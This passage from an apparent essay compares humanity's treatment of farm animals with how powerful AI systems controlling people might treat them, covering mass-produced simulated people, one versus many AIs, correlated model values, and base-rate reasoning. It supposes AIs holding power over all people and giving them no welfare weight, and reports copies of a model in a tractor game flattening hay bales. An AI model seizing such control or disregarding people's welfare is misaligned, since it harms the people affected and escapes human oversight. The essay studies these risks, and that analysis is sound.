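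The researchers consider this interpretation tentative. The questions drew attention to mental ability and held the capacity to suffer constant, so the models may simply have used the only difference they were given. If the questions had mentioned height, the models might have favoured the taller patient.

The doubt could also return about new kinds of people. An AI that was sure about biological people might be unsure about simulated people, or about people it had altered so much that human writing no longer described them. It could create these kinds of people in enormous numbers more easily than biological people.

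### Faster than breeding

Breeders took nearly fifty years to produce the modern meat chicken. An AI that could edit or simulate people wouldn't need to wait for them to grow up and have children. The human population took 48 years to double from 4 to 8 billion. At that rate, growing from one person to a million would take 20 doublings, or about 960 years. If an AI could double the number of copies of a simulated person every day, it would have a million in about 20 days.

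An AI could also correct its mistakes faster. Suppose it creates 10 billion people with a flaw that keeps them in constant distress. If it fixes the flaw after a day, it causes about 1.4 billion person-weeks of distress, less than the 8 billion that the indifferent agent causes in the earlier toy example. If it leaves the flaw for 50 years, it causes 26 trillion. How soon it fixes the flaw depends on whether its goals give it a reason to.

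The power to reshape people therefore makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. For someone who counts only suffering, the two don't balance, because an AI can't reduce suffering below zero but can keep adding more. An even chance of no suffering or a hundred units of it is, on average, fifty times worse than one unit for certain.

The odds may not be even, however, since giving welfare even a tiny weight could lead an AI to correct a painful design once for everybody. It might not do so if it wanted the feature that causes the pain. Breeders have had to stop short of a pug that can't breathe at all, because it would die, but an AI might be able to keep the human equivalent alive.

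### One agent or many

Nobody decided how many meat chickens there should be. Farmers compete on price, so a farmer who gives the birds more space may lose customers to one who doesn't, unless the law requires both to do so.

A single AI in charge of everything would have no rivals to punish it for treating people well. Under such an AI, suffering caused by competition is less likely than farming suggests. But people could still suffer if the AI cared too little about their welfare, just as a single farmer who owned every chicken on Earth might still keep them in sheds.

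Divided power has also helped animals, as when protesters threw hay to the starving herds at the Oostvaardersplassen and the government changed its policy. If one AI held all the power and thought people should starve, nobody else could feed them.

Suppose each AI has a one-in-ten chance of giving people no welfare weight. If one AI controls the lives of all 8 billion people, there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone is in danger. If a thousand AIs with independent values control 8 million people each, about a hundred of them will give people no weight, so around 800 million people are almost certain to be in danger. The expected number of people in danger is the same in both cases, but with many AIs, the other nine hundred might protect those people. But the hundred that don't care might win the competition for resources, as Millidge fears, because they spend nothing on people.

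The values of many AIs may not be independent, though. Mazeika and colleagues found that different companies' models had more similar preferences as they became more capable. They tentatively attribute this to overlapping training data. A thousand AIs that learned from the same text could share a blind spot, so people can't count on some of them for protection from the others.

Copies of one AI may not act as one agent either. Each decision in the tractor game came from a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier choices. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Terra judged hay bales "safe to flatten", while others went round them to avoid damage. An AI made up of many such copies might have no settled policy towards people, and its treatment of someone could depend on the wording of the latest instruction.

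### One species over a short time

Even if none of these differences mattered, human treatment of animals would be a small sample. The billions of animals on farms are all there because of one species' choices. Suppose we started with no idea how often a more capable kind of agent treats weaker beings badly, and thought every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. A standard rule for this situation puts the chance that the next one will behave badly at:

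**(bad cases so far + 1) ÷ (all cases so far + 2)**

The estimated probability of bad treatment is 1/2 before looking at any case and 2/3 after one bad case. Humanity's record should therefore make us somewhat more worried about AI, but it can't justify near-certainty. Even this small increase in worry assumes that humans and AIs are similar enough to belong in the same sample.

India generally prohibits hunting, while British estates release tens of millions of pheasants to be shot, so human nature alone evidently doesn't determine how people treat animals. But comparing countries is not the same as comparing independent cases with different kinds of mind, because all people share the same evolved appetites and most countries have copied the same farming methods.

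It is also unclear that animals are the right weaker beings to compare people with, since that choice already assumes something about how an AI would see people. Parents are far more capable than babies and mostly treat them very well. Colonial powers were better armed than the people they conquered and often treated them appallingly, even though both sides could speak and the victims clearly felt pain. An AI might also put people in a category of their own because people made it, a relationship that animals don't have to people.

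Finally, what we conclude from the record depends on when we look. Factory farming has existed for about 75 of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, and people's values and technology have changed throughout that time. The number of animals killed is still rising, while the share of hens in cages is falling in America and Europe, so someone could reach opposite conclusions depending on which trend they projected. In 1920, a person who wanted to know how a stronger species treats a weaker one might have pointed to the horses and mules on American farms. By 1960 most of those animals were gone, and the obvious example would have been chickens raised in crowded sheds.
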